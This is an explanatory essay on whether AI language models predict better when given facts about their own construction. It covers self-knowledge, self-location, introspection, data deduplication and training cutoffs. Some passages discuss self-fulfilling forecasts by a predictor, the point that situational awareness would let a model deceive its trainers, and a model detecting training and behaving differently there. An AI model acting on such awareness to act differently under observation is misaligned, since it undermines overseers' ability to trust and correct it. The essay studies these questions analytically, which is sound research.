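# Does Information About Its Own Construction Help an AI System Predict?

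## What a system can be told about itself, and what it might then predict

A predictor is a system that assigns probabilities to things it has not yet observed. Weather forecasting programs are predictors, and so are large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Most capable predictors contain what researchers call a world model, a part that represents how the world works (dark clouds bring rain, Paris is in France), and their predictions follow from it. A language model's world model forms as the system adjusts to huge amounts of text, rather than being written by hand. It is spread across billions of numbers that people find hard to read.

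Engineers know a lot about how an AI system was built, including its code, its architecture (the layout of the computation), the text it learned from, the training method, and the fact that it is a language model. Anyone with access to the documents can learn these construction facts. An engineer can also give them to the system, either by including them in the training text or by typing them into the prompt, the text a user supplies when using the system. The question is whether the system then predicts any better.

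Everyday comparisons suggest that information about a system can improve its results in some cases but not others. Someone who knows that her kitchen thermometer reads two degrees high can correct for the error. But a political forecaster who takes a neuroscience course probably won't predict elections any better, even though she uses her brain to make every forecast.

The usual measure of prediction quality is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. It is measured in bits, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain has a loss of −log₂ 0.8, about 0.32 bits, if it rains, and −log₂ 0.2, about 2.32 bits, if it stays dry. A forecaster who knows nothing and says 50% has a loss of exactly 1 bit either way. In a place where it rains on eight days out of ten, saying 80% every day gives an average loss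 of 0.72 bits a day, compared with 1 bit for saying 50%. Saying 99% every day gives an average of 1.34 bits, which is worse than saying 50%, because the loss on each dry day is more than 6.6 bits.

A forecaster who gives the same probability every day minimizes log loss by giving the true frequency. A predictor whose stated probabilities match the frequencies in this way is well calibrated, but it may still have room to improve. A forecaster who always says 80% will keep averaging a log loss of 0.72, while one who could tell wet days from dry ones in advance would have a loss close to zero. A construction fact therefore helps with a prediction if the same predictor has a lower log loss with the fact than without it. The fact could lower the loss by correcting the predictor's probabilities or by helping it tell cases apart.

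Log loss also drives training. An algorithm called gradient descent compares the system's predictions with the text that came next and adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. In use, the weights usually stay fixed and people only read the predictions. Steven Byrnes (2019) separates these two stages in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. His hypothetical system learns by filling in masked parts of files, and the output people later want from it plays no part in training. A system can read a fact about its construction during training without learning to use it, because gradient descent strengthens the habit of using it only if that habit lowered the loss on the training data.

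Much of this argument goes back to a short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic". Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, published it in October 2019 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* summarizes the premise as a forecasting machine that its makers ostensibly set up for accuracy, but that interferes with the world in ways they did not intend. People act on its answers, so stocks rise if it forecasts that they will. Two days later, John Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that the machine's world model might well include the machine, but only as one more object. He offered $100 to the first commenter who could explain crisply how such a machine might still go wrong.

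In the comments, Maxwell and Lukas Finnveden argued over whether training would favour a predictor that took its own influence into account, until Finnveden realised they had different training set-ups in mind. Maxwell was thinking of offline learning, in which trainers fix the situations and outcomes beforehand, so the predictor's output cannot change those outcomes. Finnveden was thinking of online learning, in which the predictor issues a forecast that can influence later events, and the loss depends on what happens. Self-fulfilling forecasts can lower the loss only in online learning. Finnveden also thought that trainers could move from one set-up to the other without noticing, because scoring forecasts after the events have happened looks much like scoring them against an archive.

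(A language model that learns from old web pages is close to the pure offline case. Only close, because the web now holds a great deal of text that language models wrote, though mostly earlier models than the one in training.)

### Three things that pass for self-knowledge

AI safety researchers usually discuss a system's knowledge of itself as situational awareness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022), following Ajeya Cotra, defines this as skill at identifying which abstract knowledge is relevant to the system itself and its circumstances, and at applying that knowledge when choosing actions. In a document he wrote at OpenAI in July 2022 and published later, Daniel Kokotajlo separated the abilities that this definition combines. Self-knowledge is how many relevant facts a model knows about the model that bears its name. These include construction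 facts, which concern how people made the system, and others such as who is in charge of deploying it. Self-location is whether those facts connect to the model's own predictions and actions. Introspection, which is close to what philosophers call privileged access, is whether the model gets any of those facts directly instead of inferring them from training data and observation.

What a system is told about itself can differ greatly from what it then predicts. Suppose the training text of a language model, M, includes a paper on M's architecture. According to the paper, M never receives single letters. Software first splits the text into chunks of several letters, called tokens, and passes each to M as one code number, which makes it hard for M to count how often a letter occurs in a word.

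If M has absorbed the paper, it has construction facts. It will correctly answer questions about how it handles text and will say that it is bad at counting letters, as any well-read outsider could. But if a user then asks M to count the e's in "bookkeeper" and state its confidence, M may answer "90%", because nothing connects the M described in the paper with the system doing the counting.

Self-location is that connection. Kokotajlo compares a system without it to a detailed map that has no "you are here" marker. *Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) borrows an example from analytic philosophy of a man who has learned various facts about Brad Pitt but doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Byrnes imagined a predictor running on a supercomputer in Mexico. The predictor reads news stories about an AI project on that supercomputer and models the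 project as well as it models anything else, but never concludes that the project is itself. Byrnes held that no amount of third-person information adds up to a first-person perspective.

Real systems might not stay in that condition. Byrnes called his post preliminary brainstorming, and a commenter replied that two of his three example systems, including a future descendant of the language model GPT-2, could easily turn out to be self-aware. Byrnes then conceded that it was not obvious that the third would lack self-awareness either. In *Predictions & Self-awareness*, Maxwell sided with Byrnes's original view, arguing that an animal recognises itself in a mirror by matching the reflection to an inborn sense of self, and that nobody has given a pure predictor such a sense.

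A model can write "I am M" without having located itself. Kokotajlo insists that a learned association between the word "I" and a name is not enough, and that facts about M must change what M predicts and does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a small behavioural test in which a model is told to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. Models with situational awareness answer in German. The test is fairly weak, because companies train their chatbots to call themselves AI systems, and that training alone might be enough to pass. Better evidence that M had located itself would be a drop in its stated confidence about its own letter counts after it had read the paper.

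Privileged access is different, and M could have it without having read any paper. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without watching their own behaviour or consulting outside evidence. For language models, as in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the question is whether a model has a kind of access to its inner states that an observer with the same behavioural data lacks. Suppose M has the spelling of some words stored from its training text and is guessing at others. If it could report, from the activity in its network at that moment, whether it was recalling a spelling or guessing, it would be reporting a current internal state.

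A model's report about itself would count as privileged only if an outsider couldn't do equally well from the transcript, and a report can sound introspective without passing that test. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes work by Song and colleagues on models that reported their own temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. The reports followed the style of the text rather than the setting. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence on request generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real one was. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could judge the temperature just as accurately.

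Having one of the three does not guarantee having the others. Kokotajlo describes a hypothetical system called OracleBot, which has read everything about itself and can predict what researchers will find when they inspect its internals, but fails every test of self-location. His GamerFriend is nearly the reverse. Its makers removed facts about neural networks from its training data, so it hardly understands what a computer program is, yet it locates itself correctly and can sense what it is currently trying to do.

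### What there is to predict

A system might use self-knowledge to predict the outside world, its own behaviour (such as which of two restaurants it would recommend), or its own success at a task. Success depends on both its behaviour and the world, since M's count is right only if it matches the word.

If M is predicting whether it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow, it gains nothing from knowing how its software splits up text or that the paper is about M. Access to its own inner state doesn't seem to help either. If M has little evidence about Lisbon, training on log loss already pushes its stated probability towards the usual frequency of rain there, whether or not M can report that its evidence is thin. *Situational awareness in Large Language Models* similarly suggests that situational awareness might arise during basic text prediction if it helped predict the next token, which the post describes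 as unlikely. Self-location could matter, even for a target outside the system, when the system is connected to what it predicts. For instance, people may act on its forecasts, or it may have learned from a selection of texts and now be guessing what else the full collection contains.

The paper helps M surprisingly little in predicting its own behaviour. Knowing that it processes tokens doesn't tell M whether it will recommend a Thai or an Italian restaurant. The complete code and weights would determine the answer in principle, but to find it M would have to work through the same computation it performs anyway when somebody asks for a restaurant. Self-location lets M apply what it has read about M's habits to questions about "you", which helps only if someone has written about those habits. Privileged access is a more promising source, because M might have some inner route to its own leanings.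 To look for one, researchers compare self-prediction, in which a model predicts its own answers or actions, with cross-prediction, in which another model predicts them.

The construction facts look most useful when a system predicts its own success. Suppose M gets 40% of its letter counts right but claims 90% confidence every time, for an average log loss of 2.05 bits per question. Reading the paper doesn't lower this loss unless M recognizes that the paper applies to it. If M does, and infers from other models with the same handicap that its confidence should be about 40%, the loss falls to 0.97 bits. That is a large reduction from one fact about text processing plus self-location. But training M on its own marked answers would also have taught it to say 40%, without any construction facts.

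Suppose M can also tell the stored spellings from the guesses. It is right 75% of the time on half the words and 5% of the time on the other half, and it states those figures. Its average loss is now 0.55 bits, lower than it could achieve by stating a single percentage for all the words. Even this needn't involve introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a case study in which a model's mechanism for recognising whether it knew of a person or thing appeared to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. Such a familiarity detector can sort questions into likely successes and likely failures without examining how the model reaches its answers.

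An outsider with a long record of M's mistakes might also reach 0.55 bits, so the score alone can't establish privileged access. Kokotajlo's proposed test controls for this with two hypothetical models, BigBot and OmegaStar, which are similar in size and design and trained on much the same data. Each predicts, question by question, whether BigBot will answer correctly and whether OmegaStar will. In his example, BigBot's predictions are 95% accurate about itself and 90% accurate about OmegaStar, while OmegaStar's are 90% accurate about both. BigBot's extra five points are hard to attribute to better training data, since OmegaStar was trained on nearly the same data. Kokotajlo took such a pattern as evidence that BigBot introspects, but it doesn't show whether OmegaStar does.

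## The argument that knowing one's own algorithm adds nothing

Kokotajlo's test would detect a model that predicts itself better than a similar model can. A 2019 argument by Maxwell gives reason to doubt that a pure predictor could gain this advantage by reading about its own code. Maxwell was concerned with safety, specifically whether a predictor would start making self-fulfilling prophecies, but his premises are just as relevant to accuracy.

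The argument starts from how a learning algorithm handles data. The algorithm looks for patterns in a table of facts about itself in the same way that it looks for patterns in a table of house prices. No step of gradient descent checks whether a document describes the network being trained.

Maxwell's next premise is that being a system doesn't bring knowledge of how the system works. People are born with brains but have to learn about neurons by studying them, mostly in brains other than their own. Maxwell puts his predictor in the same position. It runs on its code, but it can learn about that code only if the data includes a description of it.

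A predictor given a description of itself would still have to recognise it as such, and Maxwell used a comparison with the mirror test to argue that it probably wouldn't. Without an inborn sense of self to compare with the description, he wrote in *Predictions & Self-awareness*, "there is no isomorphism to notice" (an isomorphism is a match in structure). He suspected that programmers would have to write special code, an "ego", before the machine could identify itself in its own world model. He used the term dualism for the condition of lacking an ego, and offered it as a reasonable guess about future algorithms, not a proof.

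These premises support only the conclusion that facts about itself have no special value to a predictor. If such facts are ordinary data, they can still be very useful, as facts about Lisbon's climate are for predicting Lisbon's weather. The conclusion that they have no value needs another premise, that the things to be predicted have nothing to do with how the predictor works. Maxwell didn't claim that this is always true. He allowed that his machine might detect the Predict-O-Matic's history of self-fulfilling gloomy forecasts and use that regularity like any other.

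One of his examples is zip, a common file-compression program. Compression is closely related to prediction. A compressor gives shorter codes to data it assigns higher probability, and the ideal code for something with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, which is the log loss again. If someone runs zip on its own source code, it replaces repeated strings with references to earlier ones, as it would with any other program's source. The file shrinks about as much as any similar file, even though it describes the program compressing it. A programmer could add a rule that recognises this one file and replaces it with a single bit, but then the programmer would have supplied the special treatment of zip's own code.

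The other illustration is closer to modern AI. Someone hides some of the weights in one layer of a trained network, and the network has to predict them from the rest of the layer. Maxwell expected it to do terribly, because nobody had trained it for that task. The network uses the hidden weights to make its predictions, but they have never been among its inputs or the things it predicts. Maxwell did not report testing either idea, though it is hard to imagine either test turning out differently than he expected.

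### An oracle with no concept of itself

Earlier in 2019, Byrnes had proposed building such a system on purpose. The oracle in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* has a world model with no special label for the system, any part of it, or any of its effects. People would use it by asking for likely scenarios. To find a cure for cancer, for example, they would have it search its world model for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one in the next ten years. It might describe a university scientist who combines two therapies, and people would then try that combination.

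The oracle reads newspapers, so once they report the cure, it will also read about itself. Byrnes expected it to model this machine in Mexico as well as it could, perhaps even from its own source code, but only using information that anyone else could have. His oracle can therefore use facts about its construction. He even imagined people giving it a description of itself and asking how scientists might improve this type of system. The description would help with that question, but it would help just as much if the machine it described were not the oracle.

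Byrnes's clearest example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No real computer can carry it out, so he imagined a hypercomputer that could. He wrote that the resulting world model would never contain the statement "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff Induction". He later added a correction, saying that the hypercomputer chooses a predictive algorithm and that the relevant question is whether the chosen algorithm is self-unaware. He no longer found it obvious that it would be.

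That correction damages Maxwell's argument too. It may be perfectly true that a learning procedure treats all data alike, but the procedure isn't what makes the predictions in the end. Gradient descent contains no concept of a self, and neither does a search through programs, yet the thing they find may contain anything at all that lowers the loss. (Solomonoff induction has a peculiarity here, which a commenter pointed out. The method is uncomputable and every program it considers is computable, so none of them can be an exact model of the method. The commenter agreed that one of them might be an approximate model.)

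The same commenter replied more bluntly that anyone trying to predict the world will often do better if they know that they affect it. Byrnes didn't really dispute this. He wanted an oracle that would fail to recognise even blatant causal connections between its own processing and the world, because a machine that can't recognise the effects of its answers can't choose answers for those effects. This is an argument for giving up some accuracy to gain safety. He later came to think that it might mean giving up more than he had supposed, since it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something.

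### What a fact about the algorithm is worth in bits

Probability theory can say how much accuracy is at stake. Let X stand for everything the predictor has observed, Y for what it is trying to predict, and A for its own algorithm, about which it is uncertain. Start with an ideal Bayesian predictor, which assigns a probability to every possibility, revises those probabilities exactly as the evidence requires, and has unlimited time to do so. The average log loss that it expects on Y, given X, is the conditional entropy, H(Y | X). If somebody tells it A, the average becomes H(Y | X, A). The difference between them is the conditional mutual information:

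I(Y; A | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, A)

This quantity is never negative on average, although on a single occasion a true fact can make a predictor more confident of the wrong answer. It is zero when Y does not depend on A given X, which means that someone who already knew X wouldn't change any probability for Y on learning A. For example, someone who had the satellite pictures wouldn't change their forecast of tomorrow's rain in Lisbon on learning A. It is also zero if X already determines A. Once M has absorbed the paper about its architecture, an ideal predictor in M's place would gain nothing from a second copy.

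The average covers the cases that the predictor considers possible, weighted by the predictor's probabilities. It describes a real saving only to the extent that those probabilities are good.

The definition does not require A to be the predictor's own algorithm. If A is a rival's algorithm, the same calculation gives the value of knowing about the rival. So Maxwell was right that facts about oneself are ordinary data, at least for an ideal predictor. But the calculation does not show that such facts are worthless. Their value depends on Y. If the question is how to improve a certain type of system, the answer depends on the type, and I(Y; A | X) will usually be above zero.

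There is a complication about the word "own", because knowing A doesn't give M self-location. Let S be the missing piece, the fact that the system in the description is the one now answering. The value of having both facts splits into two parts:

I(Y; A, S | X) = I(Y; A | X) + I(Y; S | X, A)

A can be enough to answer a user who asks whether a system called M will count the letters in a word correctly. But if she asks M whether the count she is about to receive will be correct, and M has no information about which system is producing it, A may help very little until M also has S. Byrnes's oracle in Mexico has processed a great deal of text about A but cannot represent S.

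To see how large the saving might be, suppose a newspaper puts a long list of yes-or-no questions to M. One question in a hundred turns on M's own output. It might ask whether M, which also writes the Friday restaurant column, will recommend the Thai place over the Italian one. M guesses its own output with 80% accuracy and gives its guess a probability of 80%. (Partial self-prediction of this sort is plausible. Demski suggested in his comments on Maxwell's post that the Predict-O-Matic might well have good but imperfect guesses about what it was going to predict.) On those questions M's average loss is

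0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits.

Perfect self-knowledge would reduce M's loss on each question about its own output from 0.722 bits to zero. These questions make up 1% of the list, so the average reduction is 0.01 × 0.722, or about 0.0072 bits per question. If M loses 0.722 bits on each of the other questions, its average loss falls from 0.722 to 0.715 bits, a difference the newspaper could detect only over a very long run of questions.

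The average is small mainly because such questions are rare. If half the questions on the list depended on M's output, the average saving would be 0.36 bits. The saving also depends on how well M can already predict its own output. M could save a full bit on each such question if its predictions were no better than chance, but only 0.08 bits if they were already 99% accurate.

### Facts that a system could have deduced

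An ideal Bayesian predictor needs no time to deduce what follows from its data. Given a 600-digit number, it has the factors immediately, because the number determines them. Telling it a fact that follows from its data therefore doesn't improve its predictions, however long the deduction would take another system. The same fact can greatly help a system with limited computing time.

M's letter counting shows how an ideal predictor can differ from a trained model. Suppose M's training text contains thousands of transcripts in which somebody has marked its counts right or wrong. An ideal predictor with those transcripts would already have lowered its confidence from 90% to 40%, and on average would gain nothing further from the paper on M's architecture. But M's training may have stopped before M drew that conclusion from the scattered transcripts, and the paper states it in one sentence. If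 M applies that sentence to itself, its average loss falls from 2.05 bits to 0.97 bits per question, a reduction of 1.08 bits.

Limited computing time can also make a fact less useful than the ideal calculation implies. An ideal predictor given M's complete code and weights, along with the prompt and any random settings, would save all 0.722 bits on the restaurant question. M would save nothing unless it could carry out the computation, and if its forecast is a step in that computation, M faces a regress because it would need the forecast in order to compute it.

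So for a real system, a fact can improve prediction by more or less than the mutual information. The form of the fact matters as much as its content. "This model counts letters badly" is a tiny fraction of what the weights contain, but it would probably help M predict more than a file containing all the weights.

### Whether a simple learner would use one set of machinery for both

Maxwell thought that somebody would have to program an ego. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that training would tend to produce one even if nobody programmed it. He argued that machine learning tends to learn simple functions, so training will probably find any obvious way to simplify a model. If the data contain so much about the predictor that it has to form some model of itself, it holds the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in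 the part of its world model that describes how the Predict-O-Matic makes predictions. A network that used the same machinery for both jobs would be simpler, and it would have identified itself with its model of itself.

Maxwell mostly accepted the lean towards simplicity but thought Hubinger was assuming what he had to show. Most training data aren't about the model or the algorithm that trains it. Hubinger asked why, in that case, the predictor would build a model of itself at all, dualist or otherwise. The question is fair and narrows the dispute a good deal, because without data about the system neither of them has anything to explain.

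Maxwell also denied that there were two copies. He said the prediction machinery is code, which isn't part of the information the learner is trying to describe briefly. He brought up zip to make this point. Hubinger replied that training favours a short description of the model, not of the dataset, and that in modern systems the machinery is part of the model. With GPT-2, for instance, engineers fixed the general layout (a stack of components called transformers), and training produced everything about how the network arrives at a prediction.

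Hubinger has the stronger argument. A standard measure of simplicity in statistics adds the length of the model to the length of the data after the model has compressed them. People wrote zip's algorithm before they had the files it would compress, so the algorithm counts towards neither length. A trained network's algorithm makes up most of the model's length, and a second copy of it would add to the total. The zip example is therefore correct for zip, but it doesn't apply to a system that learned how to predict.

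The masked weights don't support Maxwell's argument much either. Hubinger granted that a network may not understand its weights, but said this was the wrong task to look at, because the network has access to its own predictive process, and so to its output. Maxwell had already conceded something close to this when he agreed that a model given labels it had produced itself would learn to predict them very easily. That is a large concession on the question of accuracy, because a system's own output is exactly what self-knowledge could help it predict.

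Maxwell continued to distinguish similarity from identity, using the example of a stapler. Someone who comes across a stapler may expect it to work like others she has seen, without thinking that they are all the same object. She might also come to suspect that a single stapler keeps moving around the office, but only if she notices a stapler each time. A predictor need not notice its own machinery, which Maxwell compared to the water one swims in.

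I think the stapler is his strongest point — no, more exactly, it is the point that Hubinger's argument leaves standing.

A network might hold a single routine for predicting how a certain kind of language model continues a text, and use it for its own outputs, its predecessor's and a rival's. That would avoid all the duplication that worried Hubinger, but the network would still lack S, the fact that one of those systems is itself. Hubinger didn't accept this. He thought that pressure towards simple models would rule out dualism altogether, but he gave no further argument that shared machinery leads to self-location.

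Hubinger also observed that people have poor models of their brains but very good models of themselves. Maxwell answered that people who meditate or take psychedelic drugs sometimes report that the ego dissolves. This suggested to him that the ego is an evolved adaptation and not something that thinking requires. He added that the human sense of self covers the whole body, including parts that matter for survival but play no role in computation. This evidence is weak. Someone who temporarily loses the sense of self had already developed one, so the reports show at most that thinking can continue without an ego, but don't show whether learning tends to produce one.

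Hubinger's mechanism is also limited in practice because a network can share routines with its self-model only where its architecture allows. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights and information passes through the layers in one direction, so an early layer can't use a routine in a later one. The network also can't determine what it would conclude after a page of written reasoning without doing something like that reasoning.

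If Hubinger is right, information about a network's construction becomes less useful to it, because a network that can already predict its own output would gain little from a paper on its architecture. His objection makes it more likely that a predictor would model itself, but it gives no reason to think that a description of the predictor's workings would improve its forecasts.

### How much language-model training rewards it

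A little over three years later, Hubinger himself argued that the reward for self-knowledge is small. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) call the incentive to become situationally aware "only minimally relevant" to performance in pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a huge collection of text. This mattered to them because a model can't set out to deceive its trainers without knowing it has trainers, so a long period without that knowledge would be safe. They warned that their claim about the incentive might stop being true under reinforcement learning, a later stage in which trainers reward a model for what it does.

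The claim is an unmeasured judgement, and Hubinger and colleagues qualify it heavily. They say that understanding how one fits into the world does improve predictions, and that this will eventually be the most efficient improvement still available to gradient descent. The newspaper example shows how both statements can hold. A saving of 0.0072 bits per question is negligible while a model is still learning grammar and geography, which save far more, but it may be among the larger savings left once the model has learned them.

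Jacob Pfau questioned the claim in a comment on the Alignment Forum version of the text. Hubinger replied that situational awareness is relevant in pre-training, but less so than in training where a model acts directly in the world. Read this way, "minimally" is a comparison with other kinds of training, which makes the claim much easier to defend.

The paper also describes how a model could do without self-location. Users could give it a description of its situation and ask what a human would do in response. The model would then have to predict a person who understands the situation, without having to recognize that the situation is its own. That would be enough for many practical purposes, although users would have to know which description to supply.

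### Where the argument fails

The argument that knowing one's own algorithm adds nothing fails when the thing to be predicted depends on the algorithm and the data don't already show that dependence. The obvious examples are a system's next answer and its chance of getting that answer right. The dependence can also arise because people act on the system's forecasts, or because the way someone selected the training text bears on what the system must now predict.

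Knowing its own design can also help a system predict machines that are entirely separate from it. If a rival company has built a system to the same published design, facts about the design help to predict the rival system. A predictor that knows it shares the design can also treat its own answers as evidence about what the rival will answer.

A system with limited computing time can predict better by knowing a fact about its own algorithm, even where an ideal predictor wouldn't. The fact has to come in a form the system can use, and the system has to connect it with what it is doing.

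The argument therefore holds for a particular system only if no traces of that system appear in what it reads or predicts, which is difficult to ensure. Byrnes noted in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* that a race condition, a bug in which a program's result depends on the timing of its hardware, could leak facts about the physical machine into the world model. One commenter thought that removing every feedback loop that carries information about the system would be enough, but doubted that anybody could do it. He had worked for a company that stripped personal details from customer data before exporting it from the EU. The company met the legal standard, but later found that it could still narrow down any customer's identity to about three people.

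## Knowing how one's own training data were selected

Removing a system's traces from its training text is a form of selection, which leaves traces of its own. Engineers train a language model on only part of what people have written. They download part of the web, discard pages that look like spam or abuse, delete repeated passages and stop collecting on some date. In training, the model predicts only the text that remains.

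Hubinger and colleagues compare this procedure to a camera. Predicting what a camera will show requires knowing something about the scene and about the camera, such as where it points. Similarly, a language model's loss depends on how well the model represents both the world and the steps that turned the world into training text. A fact about how the text was selected can therefore help the model predict text on any subject, including cooking.

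In a footnote they list ways in which a model could predict text better by understanding its own situation. The first is to model how its training data were curated. The model might also examine its own structure to help predict what other AI systems write or what machine-learning papers report. It might anticipate what AI companies will do because it understands how their systems work. If the training data included any of its own output, it might predict that output. Every item except curation concerns text written by AI systems or related to AI, so curation is the only one that applies to other text.

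It was also Jacob Pfau's main example when he questioned their low estimate of the value of self-knowledge in pre-training. He expected the gain from situational awareness to grow as engineers continued to clean their data more strictly. Hubinger quoted the footnote in reply, so the two agreed that self-knowledge could help in this way but disagreed about how much.

### The deduplication story

A day before Hubinger and colleagues posted that part of their text on the Alignment Forum, *Early situational awareness and its implications, a story* (Jacob Pfau, 2023) described what a model could gain from reading about deduplication, the deletion of repeated text.

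He assumes that the engineers choose a length, K tokens, and delete text until no run of K tokens occurs twice. The model then trains on the data once. Many passages still match for K − 1 tokens and differ on the next one. The model can already follow instructions and roughly remember text from earlier in training, so on some of these passages it retrieves the earlier occurrence of the first K − 1 tokens and the token that followed them. Several documents in the training data also describe the deduplication.

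Suppose the model reads a passage that ends in "blue", and much later must predict the token that follows the same K − 1 tokens. It remembers "blue", which would normally be the best guess. But the passage also leads it to recall the description of how the data were deduplicated, perhaps because both passages happen to be about deduplication. The model treats the description as an instruction and moves probability from "blue" to the other candidates. The loss falls, so gradient descent strengthens whatever produced the change. After this has happened enough times, the model checks for repeats regardless of what the text is about.

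Suppose the model, from memory, assigns "blue" a probability of 0.9, "red" 0.05, and all other tokens a combined 0.05. A second "blue" would complete a repeat of K tokens, and the engineers have deleted such repeats, so its true probability is zero. The remaining 0.1 must be rescaled to 1, which makes every other token ten times as likely and raises "red" to 0.5. If "red" comes next, the loss falls from 4.32 bits to 1 bit. The reduction is log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits, whichever of the other tokens comes next. It is larger for passages the model remembers better, and would be 6.64 bits if "blue" had been assigned 0.99.

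That is a lot for one token, but if the situation arose once in 100,000 tokens, the average loss would fall by only about 0.00003 bits. The model also has to detect how long the match is, not merely that the words are familiar. When only K − 2 tokens match, a second "blue" makes a match of K − 1, which the engineers allow, so "blue" is again the best guess.

Pfau calls the rule anti-inductive, because past experience of "blue" becomes a reason not to expect it. Where the two passages make conflicting claims, the rule rewards the model for contradicting what it learned earlier. The rule also makes predictions worse outside training, where a user who types the opening of a famous speech probably wants the familiar ending. If "blue" has a 90% chance of coming next there and the rule has lowered the model's estimate to 0.1%, the loss when "blue" appears is 9.97 bits instead of 0.15. The model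 would do best to apply the rule only in training. Pfau noted that duplicates could signal that the model is outside training, since complete repeats occur only there.

### A description or a habit

Pfau didn't expect real training to meet his assumptions exactly. The most important one is that the model makes a single pass through a collection without repeats, so that each passage changes what can come later. Statisticians often assume instead that training examples are independent draws from a fixed source. If the trainers drew each passage at random and then put it back, reading the "blue" passage once wouldn't stop it from coming up again, and the model would have no reason to rule "blue" out. Pfau conceded that independent sampling may remove the incentive, and thanked Julian Michael for pressing him on the point. On a second pass through the same collection, the model would have reason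 to predict "blue", because every passage would return word for word.

A commenter raised a different objection, that gradient descent could teach the network to avoid completing a repeat without using the description, which would save the same 3.32 bits. To use the description, the commenter argued, a network has to activate its representation of the text, work out what the text implies, check the current passage against that, and change its prediction in the layers that remain. Pfau replied that the last two abilities are necessary for following any instruction, such as turning a tweet into a haiku, and that GPT-3.5 already had them. He was unsure about working out the implications.

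The commenter is probably right about deduplication alone, since the training data would supply the correction repeatedly. But the commenter also saw how the description could still help. If a document contains a long series of statements that keep proving useful for prediction, the network might come to rely on the ones it has had no chance to confirm.

That suggests an experiment in which the engineers delete repeats of 50 tokens in English and 30 tokens in Portuguese, describe both rules in the training documents, and hold back all the Portuguese near-repeats until late in training. If the probability of the remembered token drops the first time the model processes a Portuguese match of 29 tokens, the model must be using the description, because it could not have learned the figure 30 from anything else in the data. If the probability drops only after many Portuguese examples, the model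 has learned the pattern from those examples. The engineers could check this with a false description. If they wrote 40 in the documents but deleted at 50, a model that relied on the documents would at first give "blue" too low a probability after 39 matching tokens, where "blue" is still likely.

Pfau proposed toy experiments of this general kind, with small datasets that follow a cleaning rule and include an explanation of it, but he reported no results. Berglund and colleagues later tested whether models act on descriptions in their training documents, though those descriptions were not about data cleaning. A model that passed Pfau's tests would show out-of-context reasoning, the use of a fact learned in training that isn't in the prompt. One definition in LessWrong's *Situational Awareness* amounts to a strong form of that ability, applied to statements about the model's own situation.

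### What the filter took out

A habit can replace the description only where the training data show what the filter did, and often they don't. Suppose one in five restaurant reviews on the web is negative, and a filter against bad language deletes three-quarters of the negative ones. Out of every 100 reviews, 80 positive and 5 negative remain, so a model trained on them will predict that about 6% of reviews are negative. Its average loss on reviews from the open web is 0.89 bits, compared with 0.72 for a forecaster who knows the true figure.

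More training on the same text can't fix this, because 6% is correct within that text and gradient descent would penalise a prediction of 20%. After deployment, though, the model could correct its figure if it recognised that the filter had been applied to its own training data and knew roughly how much the filter removed. Pollsters make the same kind of correction when they know which people tend not to answer the phone.

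A familiar example of data selection is the training cutoff, the date on which the engineers stopped collecting text, which excludes everything that happened later. Hubinger and colleagues treat the date of a text as a hidden variable that a model has to estimate, and they think it is unclear whether a model trained only on data from the past will generalise to later times.

Suppose a user asks M, the language model of the earlier examples, whether the head of a government agency is still in office. M's training data end two years ago, and the post changes hands with a 20% chance each year, so the chance that she is still there is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If M ignores the gap and assigns 95%, its average loss on such questions is 1.60 bits. If M uses its cutoff and today's date to assign 64%, the loss is 0.94 bits. If M wrongly placed its cutoff three years ago, it would assign 51%, and the loss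 would be 0.99 bits. Most of the benefit therefore comes from allowing for the gap at all, even with an imprecise cutoff.

### Whether models know their own cutoff

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) put 1,713 questions about news events to more than 30 models. It ordered the answers by event date and used a statistical method to find the points where they suddenly got worse. It then compared those points with the cutoff each developer had published and the one each model gave when asked.

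| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Last measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Most of the models gave a date earlier than the last drop. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss-120b's answer, September 2021, reflects either very cautious training or poor self-assessment. They didn't test whether the model may instead have picked up the date from text by or about GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model with that cutoff. If so, gpt-oss-120b would have a correct fact about how a different system was built.

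The developer's date is an imperfect standard. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a model's knowledge can run a few months past that date. Its knowledge can also end well before it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on monthly American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021, more than two years before the drop in its knowledge of the news, yet it claimed to know such facts up to early 2023. GPT-5's knowledge and its claims to knowledge both ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's date. A single cutoff is evidently a crude summary of what a model has retained, since big news stories produce far more text than one month's inflation figure.

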